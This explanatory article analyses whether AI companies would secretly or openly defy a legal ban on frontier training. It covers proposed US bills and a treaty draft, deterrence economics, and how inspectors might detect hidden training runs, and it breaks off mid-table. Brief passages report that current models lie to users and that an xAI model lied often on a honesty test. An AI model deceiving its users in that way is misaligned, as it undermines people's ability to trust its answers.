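# Would AI companies defy a legal ban on frontier training, and what would deter them?

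## What a training ban would forbid, and what defying it would mean

A ban on frontier AI training would be a law or treaty that forbids companies to build AI models beyond a set limit, either temporarily (a pause) or permanently. As far as the public record shows, no such ban was in force anywhere in early December 2026, but two members of the US Congress have introduced one, and a group of researchers has drafted a treaty that would impose one worldwide. It is unclear whether companies would obey either one. A company whose business depends on building ever stronger models has a reason to continue in secret, but it also has a great deal to lose. Which matters more depends first on what exactly the law forbids, since some rules are much easier to break secretly than others.

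### Frontier training runs

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. The biggest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which are set through training rather than by hand. In the first stage, called pretraining, computers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and other data, measure the errors in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce them. In the next stage, called post-training, developers fine-tune the model on narrower material or reward it for solving problems. A frontier training run is the computation that produces, or substantially improves, a model at or near the most capable level of its time. Using a finished model to answer users' questions is called inference, which is separate from training but can run on the same chips.

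Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 of these (a one followed by 15 zeros) per second at the precision typical of training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s running continuously would need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP.

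Few organisations can pay for this. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. At that price, ten thousand would cost over $300 million, not counting the building, electricity or staff. The companies that spend on this scale include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and a few rivals in China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, has a special category, the "very large frontier developer", for firms that over three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

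### Compute thresholds and capability definitions

Legislators who want a ban worry about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. A developer does know in advance roughly how many chips a training run will use and for how long, and an inspector with access to the site can check those figures. Rules therefore use a compute threshold, a number of operations above which they cover a training run. A threshold also leaves most AI development unrestricted. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, argues for a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP partly because the vast majority of AI development needs far less.

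The number is a guess. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and other planners have proposed different limits. One scheme in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above 10^23 FLOP and would set a further limit at 2.5 × 10^25. Another would reserve everything above 10^24 for a multinational consortium. A third gives no figure and would stop development at a level of "unacceptable risk".

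A fixed compute threshold would also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP a few years from now will be more capable than one trained at that scale today, potentially much more. A ban meant to hold capabilities still would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold. The FRONTIER Act, which regulates frontier models without banning them, lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it. That makes sense for sparing smaller firms as chips get cheaper, but it would be a poor design for a ban.

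A ban could instead define forbidden models by their abilities. That would cover a dangerous model however little computation went into it, but a company may not learn that it has broken the ban until after it has done so. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. While a company that exceeds a limit of 10^25 operations has almost certainly done so knowingly, one whose model turns out more capable than expected may have broken the ban by accident, and a prosecutor would have a hard time proving otherwise.

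A law could also target neither. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced *S. 4214* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on AI's dangers. Inspectors could hardly miss a breach, but the bill would not restrict training in existing data centres.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most concrete national proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, combines a capability definition with a compute threshold. Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

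The bill's permanent ban is based on capability. Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors' press release, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors seem to have narrowed the wording during September. Their earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to that level. A model only as good as people would have fallen under the earlier wording but might escape the later one.

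The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this second capability rule could apply sooner than the first. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Current models may already meet this description or come close, depending on how the final text defines "deceive" and how regulators interpret it. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models, especially reasoning models, lie to their users.

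Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the temporary pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a threshold taken from the bill's section-by-section summary. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Read literally, this goes well beyond giant new training runs, because a security fix to a model already on sale would count as a modification if it required retraining. The bill would not automatically take existing chatbots away from users.

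The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The head of the department would adjust the 10^25 figure every year. A company could not tell whether it would be waiting six months or several years, which could affect whether it complied. An administration that opposed the scheme could prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed.

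Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence. It would have to submit plans before development and win final approval before public release. The department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet or shut down. Individuals who break these rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

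### The treaty draft

Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide limit ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above that level. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit for post-training would be 10^23 FLOP, which would stop developers from improving an existing model with a very large second round of training.

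These limits would forbid new training runs as large as some that companies have already completed. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither was the largest model of its time. People could keep using current AI, but developers could not train comparable models again without permission to exceed the limit.

Two other rules support the threshold. The coalition would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring, because better algorithms could otherwise let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer chips. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100 chips) outside a monitored facility. At the working rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so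 a violator who wanted to get there much sooner would need far more chips than the rule permits.

The table sets the main thresholds side by side, with the number of chips that a 30-day run would take on the same assumptions.

| Training compute | H100s for a 30-day run | What would apply above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | about 10 | Approval and monitoring, in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues |
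| 10^24 FLOP | about 1,000 | Prohibition, in the same draft |
| 10^25 operations | about 10,000 | The pause, then charters, in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| 10^26 operations | about 100,000 | Published safety frameworks and audits for large developers, in the FRONTIER Act |

Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide halt because of competition. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The halt they propose could last decades, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

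### Where legislation stood in December 2026

When the press last reported on the Sanders-Casar bill, in early November, the Senate version was still in the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee and the House version was still in the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants Democrats to put the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1". President Trump would still be an obstacle, because his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models,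 and a charter system is very close to mandatory licensing.

Other proposals would regulate frontier training but allow it to continue. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, in its text of 22 July 2026, would require large developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and to hire independent auditors every year. Anthropic has also promoted a bill, though Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, describes it as hardly strict. He says the company's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would override certain state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models except where they pose imminent catastrophic harm.

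Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much more than that on 30 November. He proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models, independent tests with the government able to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He did not propose a ban. "Stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", he wrote, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is some evidence that a leading company can bear a delay, but weak evidence about a compulsory pause, since Anthropic chose this delay and could end it at any time.

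### Four responses to a ban

If Congress passed the pause as written, a company determined to keep building stronger models would have four options, and only the first two would always break the law.

Covert violation means breaking the ban while hiding it from the authorities. A company might do a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations in data centres it had declared to be serving customers. It would most naturally disguise training as inference, because both can use the same chips, so monitoring in the treaty draft starts with telling them apart.

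Open defiance means breaking the ban without hiding it. The company would announce that it will keep training, call the statute unconstitutional, and leave the government to decide whether to send marshals to enforce it. A company that stops training and then sues to overturn the ban is still complying with it.

Lawful avoidance means obeying the letter of the ban while pursuing what it was meant to prevent. The company might end its run at 9 × 10^24 operations and put the savings into better algorithms until the smaller model matches the one it was not allowed to build.

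Finally, the company could relocate its training to a country without a ban, perhaps through a foreign affiliate. Whether that is legal depends on how far the home country's law reaches abroad.

Each of these calls for a different remedy. Better detection does little to stop a company that trains openly, since stopping it depends mainly on the government's willingness to act. A run of 9 × 10^24 operations is not an offence, so heavier penalties would not deter it. Some cases are hard to classify, because a company might split its training into stages that each fall below the threshold and call this avoidance, while a prosecutor calls it a violation. The FRONTIER Act addresses one version of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total.

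### Whether companies could evade a ban at all

Sceptics expect any ban to fail because companies and researchers would get round it. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* relays the argument that superintelligence is an evolving form of knowledge, which the United States could no more outlaw than it could outlaw mathematics. Bullock reads Anthropic's lobbying as a sign that the company wants to race ahead with as little oversight as possible. That would give it a motive to defy a ban, although he was describing politics and did not accuse anyone of planning to break a law. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which firms could not easily hide or secretly move abroad. The comparison with mathematics is a stronger objection to limits on research, and perhaps to limits on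 small runs using a few hundred chips, than to a ban on 10,000-chip runs by companies whose buildings are easy to find. Which side is right depends on how long dangerous models will keep needing that many chips, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that new development methods could make their plan less effective.

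## The deterrence calculation: what a company gains and what it risks

A company tempted to train in secret would have to weigh the value of the forbidden model against the chance of getting caught and what it would then lose. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, argued that lawbreakers have much the same motives as other people and differ mainly in their costs and benefits. In his model, which is standard in economics, people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the best lawful use of the same time and money, after allowing for the chance of conviction. Boards don't decide this way, but the model helps identify which quantities matter and roughly how large they would have to be.

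### The basic condition

Let G be the company's gain from the violation, compared with complying. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the authorities find the violation within a stated time, and let F be the penalty in money. Suppose for now that punishment always follows detection and that the company cares only about the average outcome. If it can keep its gain even when caught, it ends up with G − F after detection and G otherwise, which averages out at G − pF. The ban therefore deters the company when

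pF ≥ G

The expected penalty, pF, is the probability of detection (p) multiplied by the fine (F). A $10 billion fine with a 10% chance of detection has an expected cost of $1 billion, so it deters only companies that stand to gain $1 billion or less.

*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), a survey of the research that followed Becker, gives the textbook rule for setting the fine, F. If the chance of detection, p, is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by p, because people will then break the law only when they gain more than everyone else loses. That makes sense for some kinds of pollution. Legislators who ban frontier training want no violations at all, so they would have to base the expected penalty on the company's gain, which is much harder for a government to estimate than the number of chips in a building.

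In Becker's model, a government can save money on inspectors by raising fines, since writing a larger fine into a statute costs almost nothing. If it halves the chance of detection (p) and doubles the fine (F), the expected penalty stays the same. For offenders who care only about that average, the cheapest policy is therefore a tiny chance of detection combined with an enormous fine. This stops working for a training ban once the fine exceeds what the company can pay, though a legislature might still find the low cost attractive.

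### When the company also loses the model

A court could take away what the violation produced as well as imposing a fine. This is forfeiture, and here it might mean deleting the secret model or confiscating the profits from it. The company now ends up with −F if caught and G if not, and the condition becomes

p ≥ G / (G + F)

If F is zero, the right-hand side equals 1, so forfeiture without a further penalty deters only a company that is sure to be caught. Merschat (2025), in *(Dis)Incentivizing Securities Fraud*, cites a US federal judge who complained in 1983 that an insider trader who only has to hand back his profits risks very little. Merschat calculates that if the authorities catch a third of frauds, it would be enough for those caught to pay three times their gains, through forfeiture plus a penalty of twice the gain. This matches the formula, since G / (G + 2G) is one third.

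Forfeiture also makes better detection more effective relative to larger penalties. Suppose the gain is $100 billion, the penalty is another $100 billion and the chance of detection is 20%. The violation is then worth $60 billion on average. Doubling the penalty reduces that to $40 billion, but doubling the chance of detection reduces it to $20 billion, because a company that is caught loses the model as well as paying the penalty.

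Judges have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity. Becker showed that, in his model, this implies that offenders enjoy risk. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, an article in The Journal of Legal Studies, shows that the implication no longer holds once the model includes forfeiture. A cautious board could therefore also respond more to a higher chance of being caught than to a larger fine.

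*Forfeiture of Illegal Gain* (Bowles, Faure and Garoupa, 2005) sees forfeiture as a useful addition to fines for offences that are hard to detect because offenders commit them in small steps and the victims do not notice. A covert training run could go unnoticed in this way because it causes no immediate loss to anyone outside the company. It would also involve small steps if the company split the run into stages.

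Courts may not recover the whole gain, because somebody might have copied the weights and engineers would remember what they learned from the run. If a court can take back only a share k of the gain, the required detection probability rises to G / (kG + F).

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has published an estimate of what a secret frontier model would be worth. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That same month Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If a successful secret run added 5% to the value of a company that size, G would be $70 billion, which matches the revenue figure only by coincidence. The fine is assumed to be 3% of annual revenue, or $2.1 billion.

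If the company keeps the model, the fine won't deter it even when detection is certain, because the company pays $2.1 billion for something worth $70 billion. If it also forfeits the model, the ban deters only when the probability of detection, p, reaches 70 / 72.1, or about 97%. With a fine ten times larger, p would still have to reach 77%. But if getting caught means losing the model and the company's entire $1.4 trillion value, p needs to reach only 70 / 1,470, or about 5%.

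The next table varies the gain and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

| Assumed gain from the secret run | Detection probability needed: forfeiture and a $2.1 billion fine | Detection probability needed: forfeiture and loss of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| $14 billion (1% of the company's value) | 87% | 1% |
| $70 billion (5%) | 97% | 5% |
| $700 billion (50%) | over 99% | 33% |
| $1.4 trillion (100%) | over 99% | 50% |
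| $14 trillion (ten times its value) | over 99% | 91% |

If a court could recover only half of the $70 billion through forfeiture, the $2.1 billion fine would again fail to deter at any detection probability, while the threat to the whole company would still deter at a detection probability of about 5%.

That 5% assumes directors believe that detection would end the company. They might doubt that a government would dissolve a firm whose software its own agencies and much of its economy use. If they put the chance of dissolution after detection at one in ten, the average loss beyond forfeiture falls to $140 billion and the required p rises to 33%. Even the threat of dissolution may therefore require quite good inspections to deter a company.

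### Penalties larger than the company

The $1.4 trillion is also a ceiling, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. In his corporate example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, since the most it can lose is $100 million. Likewise, if the threat to take everything a company owns is already credible, raising the penalty for illegal training to $10 trillion would add no deterrence.

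One result from Shavell's model of accidents is more encouraging for a ban. A firm with few assets takes too little care if it must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. But if it owes nothing when it has been careful, it may take full care even though it could never cover the harm, because care then removes the liability entirely instead of making it slightly less likely. A training ban is closer to this second rule, since a company that doesn't train owes nothing (unless a court makes a mistake). A ban can therefore deter a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe, as long as losing what it owns would outweigh its gain from cheating.

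The ban itself could weaken that deterrent, however. Investors value a frontier developer partly for models it has not yet built, so a law forbidding those models would probably cut its share price. If the $1.4 trillion company's value fell to $700 billion, the detection probability needed to deter a $70 billion violation would rise from 5% to 9%. At $140 billion, it would be 33%. A company near bankruptcy, still paying for data centres it can no longer fill with training work, would have almost nothing to lose.

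A company could also create this situation deliberately by running the project through a subsidiary with few assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two possible remedies. A government can require firms to hold enough assets before they enter a dangerous business, or it can require them to buy liability insurance. Insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and otherwise weakens their incentive to take care. It seems a poor fit for covert training, since a company that hides a run from inspectors would also hide it from its insurer. An asset requirement looks more promising, but it adds no deterrence if nobody inspects the subsidiary's chips.

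Executives face a different calculation from shareholders. They may own only a small part of the company, and they cannot personally pay a fine in the billions. Polinsky and Shavell note that prison can help deter employees who have too little money for financial penalties to be enough, even if their employer could pay the full fine.

Making every penalty as severe as possible also removes the incentive to keep a violation small. If any run above 10^25 operations means dissolution, a company that has already decided on 2 × 10^25 risks no further punishment by going to 10^26. Polinsky and Shavell call the solution marginal deterrence, which means punishing worse violations more heavily. Authorities can achieve something similar by making worse violations easier to catch. Larger runs probably are easier to catch, since they need more chips or more time.

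### Attitudes to risk

The calculation so far assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes. A risk-averse board would give extra weight to the possibility of losing everything. Suppose the directors value money by its square root, a common textbook model of caution in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. With $70 billion to gain and the whole $1.4 trillion company to lose, they would refuse to defy the ban once the probability of detection reached about 2.4%, rather than the 5% needed to deter a company that cares only about averages.

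It is unclear whether AI companies are cautious in this sense. Shareholders with varied portfolios can absorb the loss of one company. A founder with most of their wealth in the firm has more to fear, but people who found such companies have usually taken large risks before and succeeded. The square-root figure is probably best read as showing that attitudes to risk can halve or double the required p when the threat is severe, but they cannot make a $2.1 billion fine an adequate deterrent.

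Directors can act only on how likely they think they are to be caught. Polinsky and Shavell point out that offenders may take time to notice when a government spends more on enforcement, and the extra spending deters nobody until they do. An authority that kept its methods for finding hidden chips entirely secret might catch more violators but would deter fewer companies. It would probably do better to publish enough to show companies how likely it is to find a large training run, while withholding details that would help them evade detection.

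Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken deterrence. Suppose an investigation clears a guilty company with probability a and convicts an innocent one with probability b. In Polinsky and Shavell's treatment, a fine then deters as if the expected penalty were (1 − a − b)pF rather than pF. With a at 20% and b at 10%, the deterrent falls by 30%. Wrongful convictions contribute to this because a company that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. Under a training ban, an inspector could cause a wrongful conviction by mistaking heavy inference for training.

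### Delay and concealment

A single value of p also hides the question of when detection happens. Nash (1986), in *Optimal Civil Penalties*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), studies violations that continue until somebody stops them. Let g be the company's gain per year, r its annual discount rate (how much less it values money a year later), T the years until detection and P the penalty. With E standing for the average over possible values of T, the violation is worth

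g × (1 − E[e^(−rT)]) / r − P × E[e^(−rT)]

The company weighs the value of its yearly gains until detection against the penalty, which it counts for less the later it comes. If the yearly rate of detection stays constant, the penalty needed to deter the company does not depend on the discount rate and must be at least the yearly gain multiplied by the average number of years until detection.

Nash used FTC records to estimate how long violations go undetected. Companies that violated the agency's orders had done so for an average of 3.1 years before it caught them, and he thought 3.6 years was more accurate after correcting for a bias in the data. If a secret model earned its owner $14 billion a year and went undetected for 3.1 years, the penalty would have to exceed about $43 billion to deter the company. The comparison is loose because the sample contains only firms that the FTC caught,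 and false advertising leaves very different traces from a cluster of 10,000 chips.

Still, at that rate of detection, the authorities would have only about an 8% chance of finding a three-month training run before it ended, compared with nearly one in two over two years. A government relying on ordinary regulatory detection would usually be looking for a finished model, which fits on storage devices, instead of a running cluster.

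Delay helps the violator more when the risk is low at first and rises later. Nash expected this in cases that depend on consumers' complaints, since complaints take time to accumulate. An AI company might face a similar pattern if staff gradually left and talked about the violation. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1.4 trillion loss five years away is equivalent to losing about $870 billion today, and some of the executives who made the decision may have left by then.

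The company can also spend money to lower p by hiding the run. *A Note on the Deterrence Effects of the Forfeiture of Illegal Gains* (Friehe, 2011) shows that forfeiture can increase crime when offenders can invest in avoiding detection. The effect should be milder for a single yes-or-no decision about one training run, because the company could have bought the same concealment without the threat of forfeiture. But the more it stands to lose, the more it will pay to hide. With $70 billion at stake, it would readily spend $1 billion to disguise a run, and inspectors who had estimated p from careless offenders would have overestimated it.

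### What a secret model would be worth

A company can't openly advertise an illegally trained model, license it or show it to investors, so the 5% gain in the example may be too high. If secrecy destroyed four-fifths of the value, G would fall to $14 billion. A believable threat to the whole company would then deter at a 1% chance of detection, but the $2.1 billion fine with forfeiture would still require an 87% chance.

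The remaining value would come mostly from internal use. The company could have the model write software, search for better training methods or help design a successor. A model that speeds up the development of the next one is commercially valuable even if no customer ever sees it. Amodei seems to take internal use seriously too, though for safety reasons. According to Common Dreams, his November proposals would also require companies to assess risks before deploying advanced models internally.

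Secret research could also improve legal products. A large model can generate training examples for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The company might keep the smaller model below the compute threshold, sell it, and attribute its unusual quality to clever algorithms.

A company might even sell the forbidden model under a false description. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an episode at Google that shows how hard it can be for outsiders to know which model they are using. In February 2026 Google updated a product called Deep Think, and its score on a reasoning test jumped to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new safety evaluations, a spokesperson said that the product ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further evaluations. A week after the update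 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model since the update. No law forbade that, but if her inference is right, users spent a week with an unannounced frontier model. The jump in the score attracted attention, so a company disguising an illegal model would have to hold back its performance or explain the improvement.

The value of a secret model also depends on how long the ban lasts. During a short pause, a company might train in secret to be first on the market when the pause ends. The charter system in the Sanders-Casar bill would make that harder, because a company applying for a charter could not easily explain a model that already existed. Under a permanent ban, the company could never legally release the model, but it could use it internally for much longer.

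### What rivals do to the gain

Companies train new models partly to keep customers from leaving for a rival's newer model. If a ban stopped all of its rivals, a company would no longer have this reason to train. But it would also gain more by cheating, because a lead that might have lasted a few months in open competition could last as long as the ban.

A rough formula puts the two together. Let W be what the company wins by cheating alone, L what it loses if a rival cheats while it complies, and q the chance, in the company's own estimate, that the rival is cheating. If both cheat, assume that neither gets ahead. The gain from cheating is then

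G = qL + (1 − q)W

Suppose W is $70 billion and L is $210 billion. A company that fully trusts its rival to comply expects to gain $70 billion by cheating. A company that thinks its rival has an even chance of cheating expects to gain $140 billion. If the whole company is at stake, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 5% in the first case to 9% in the second.

Inspections therefore raise the chance of catching the company and also reassure it that its rivals are not training in secret. A national ban can reassure it only about domestic rivals, because foreign competitors could keep training legally. The draft treaty tries to close this gap by including China. If L is smaller than W, however, suspicion of rivals instead reduces the gain from cheating, because a company that expects others to cheat no longer expects to be the only one ahead.

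### A leader who expects decisive power

The bottom row of the table shows where deterrence starts to fail. If executives think a secret model would be worth ten times as much as their company is now, even the threat of losing the whole company deters them only if the chance of detection is above 91%. Someone who expected the model to bring control over whole industries or governments might value it even more.

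Such a leader might believe that the finished model would protect the company from punishment, perhaps by making it indispensable to the state. They would then expect no penalty for detection after completion, so p has to mean the chance of discovery while the run is still going. A leader could also convince themselves that breaking the law was a duty, because somebody worse would otherwise build the model first. Amodei has not used his warning about authoritarian states to defend breaking a law, but someone else could use it that way.

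To stop people who think this way, the authorities would need incapacitation, which means making a violation impossible instead of punishing it. Polinsky and Shavell mention taking away a driver's licence or a firm's right to operate in a market, and note that the case for such measures does not depend on how likely the authorities were to catch the offender. For a training ban, the equivalent would be keeping enough chips out of the company's control. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many executives have such hopes for a single training run. Those who do would probably want a very large run, and 100,000 H100s are far harder to hide than 1,000.

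### What companies say about stopping together

Company leaders often say that competition keeps them from slowing down. If they mean it, a ban that bound everybody would remove their main reason for breaking it. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Gallagher recounts that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". She concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

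In the terms used above, Kaplan was describing L. A company that would accept a pause if its rivals also had to stop might give his explanation, but so might one that wanted to keep training regardless and needed a respectable reason. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who fund billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate the lost returns. Those investors would still want returns under a ban, but they could also lose their money if the company broke it.

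Amodei's position is more demanding than Kaplan's remark but does not include a promise to pause with others. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. In November, he called for a legal speed limit on using AI to build more advanced AI, and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement and does not cover what the company would do if Congress reached that conclusion first.

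Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that in practice it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A law that banned models based on their abilities would put the same pressure on every developer, with more money at stake, while a compute threshold would leave less room for it.

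Other companies have read their own rules narrowly when a release was at stake. Under its published framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. When critics said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards required by OpenAI's framework, OpenAI called the framework ambiguous. Both companies argued about definitions in public, and neither hid its product. That looks more like lawful avoidance than covert violation, and it suggests that under a ban, disputes over what counts as a training run would be at least as common as secret data centres.

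None of these episodes shows how the companies would respond to a serious penalty, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise loses some reputation and little else. The penalty F was therefore close to zero in every case. Polinsky and Shavell observe that private gains from bad conduct are often large enough to overwhelm moral incentives, which is why societies use formal law enforcement. A company that has broken voluntary promises may well obey a law that could destroy it, and making good promises today doesn't guarantee that a company would obey.

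A company's statement that it would stop if everyone else did is weak evidence of its intentions, because a company that planned to cheat would say the same. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI policy director who has criticised Anthropic's lobbying, thinks a better test would be to write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. He predicts that it will not, but says he would love to be wrong. Amodei has already proposed placing independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies, which a company planning to cheat would have reason to fear. If a company accepted them permanently, with access to its training clusters and the right to report what they found, any cheating would be more likely to be detected. Accepting those terms would be much better evidence of the company's intentions than anything its executives have said about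 pausing.

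## How a secret training run would be found: power, buildings, chips and computing records

The probability of detection, which the deterrence formulas treat as a single number, p, would depend on where the company trained. If it used a site unknown to the authorities, someone would have to find the building or the chips. If it used a data centre that lawfully serves customers, inspectors would know the address but would have to work out what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, organises its plan for policing AI treaties around this split between undeclared and declared computing. The evidence differs a great deal between the two, but a bigger run is easier to catch in either case.

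### The size of a run in chips and electricity

A training run of 10^25 operations takes roughly 290,000 chip-days (days of work by one chip) at the rate assumed earlier of 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100, or about a month on 10,000 chips. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes fifty times as much, or 14.5 million chip-days, which is four years on 10,000 chips or almost five months on 100,000.

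*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip. The table applies that figure to runs of different sizes.

| Size of run | Chip-days | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Power drawn during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | about 1,000 | 1 MW |
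| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | about 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 14.5 million | about 480,000 | 480 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | about 960,000 | 960 MW |

The largest cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified draw up to 500 MW. A month-long training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need about the same power, and one of 10^25 operations would need about 10 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a company using them would need less power than the table shows.

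Two of the treaty proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would limit training runs to 10^27 operations, a limit that is relatively easy to police. To exceed it within a month, a company would need nearly a million H100s and the output of a large power station. Exceeding a limit of 10^25 in the same time would take about a hundredth of that, and exceeding the 10^24 limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would take about a thousandth.

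Inspectors also cannot assume that a run will take only a month. Spread over a year, a run of 10^25 operations needs about 800 chips and less than 1 MW, while one of 5 × 10^26 still needs 40,000 chips and 40 MW. A low threshold covers more of the models that might be dangerous, but the smallest runs that break it are very hard to find. This may matter less for the leading developers, who have probably trained models above 10^25 already and would gain little from a run only slightly larger than that.

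### Finding a site that nobody declared

Electricity suppliers are well placed to notice a large new site. Most commercial buildings use far more power by day than at night, while a data centre's consumption hardly changes. A steady 10 MW load is easy to see in a utility's records, but many lawful customers have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and the estimate is probably too low. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also run around the clock, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, averaging about 75 MW each. Utility records could give inspectors a list of addresses to visit, but would not show which ones contained AI chips.

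Satellite images can narrow that list because they show cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and operators of a 10 MW site usually remove it with rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. About 43% of US commercial buildings larger than roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Ten thousand H100s fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside a building that small would look unusual.

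Smaller sites lose this distinguishing feature, as Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis shows.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How many others look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
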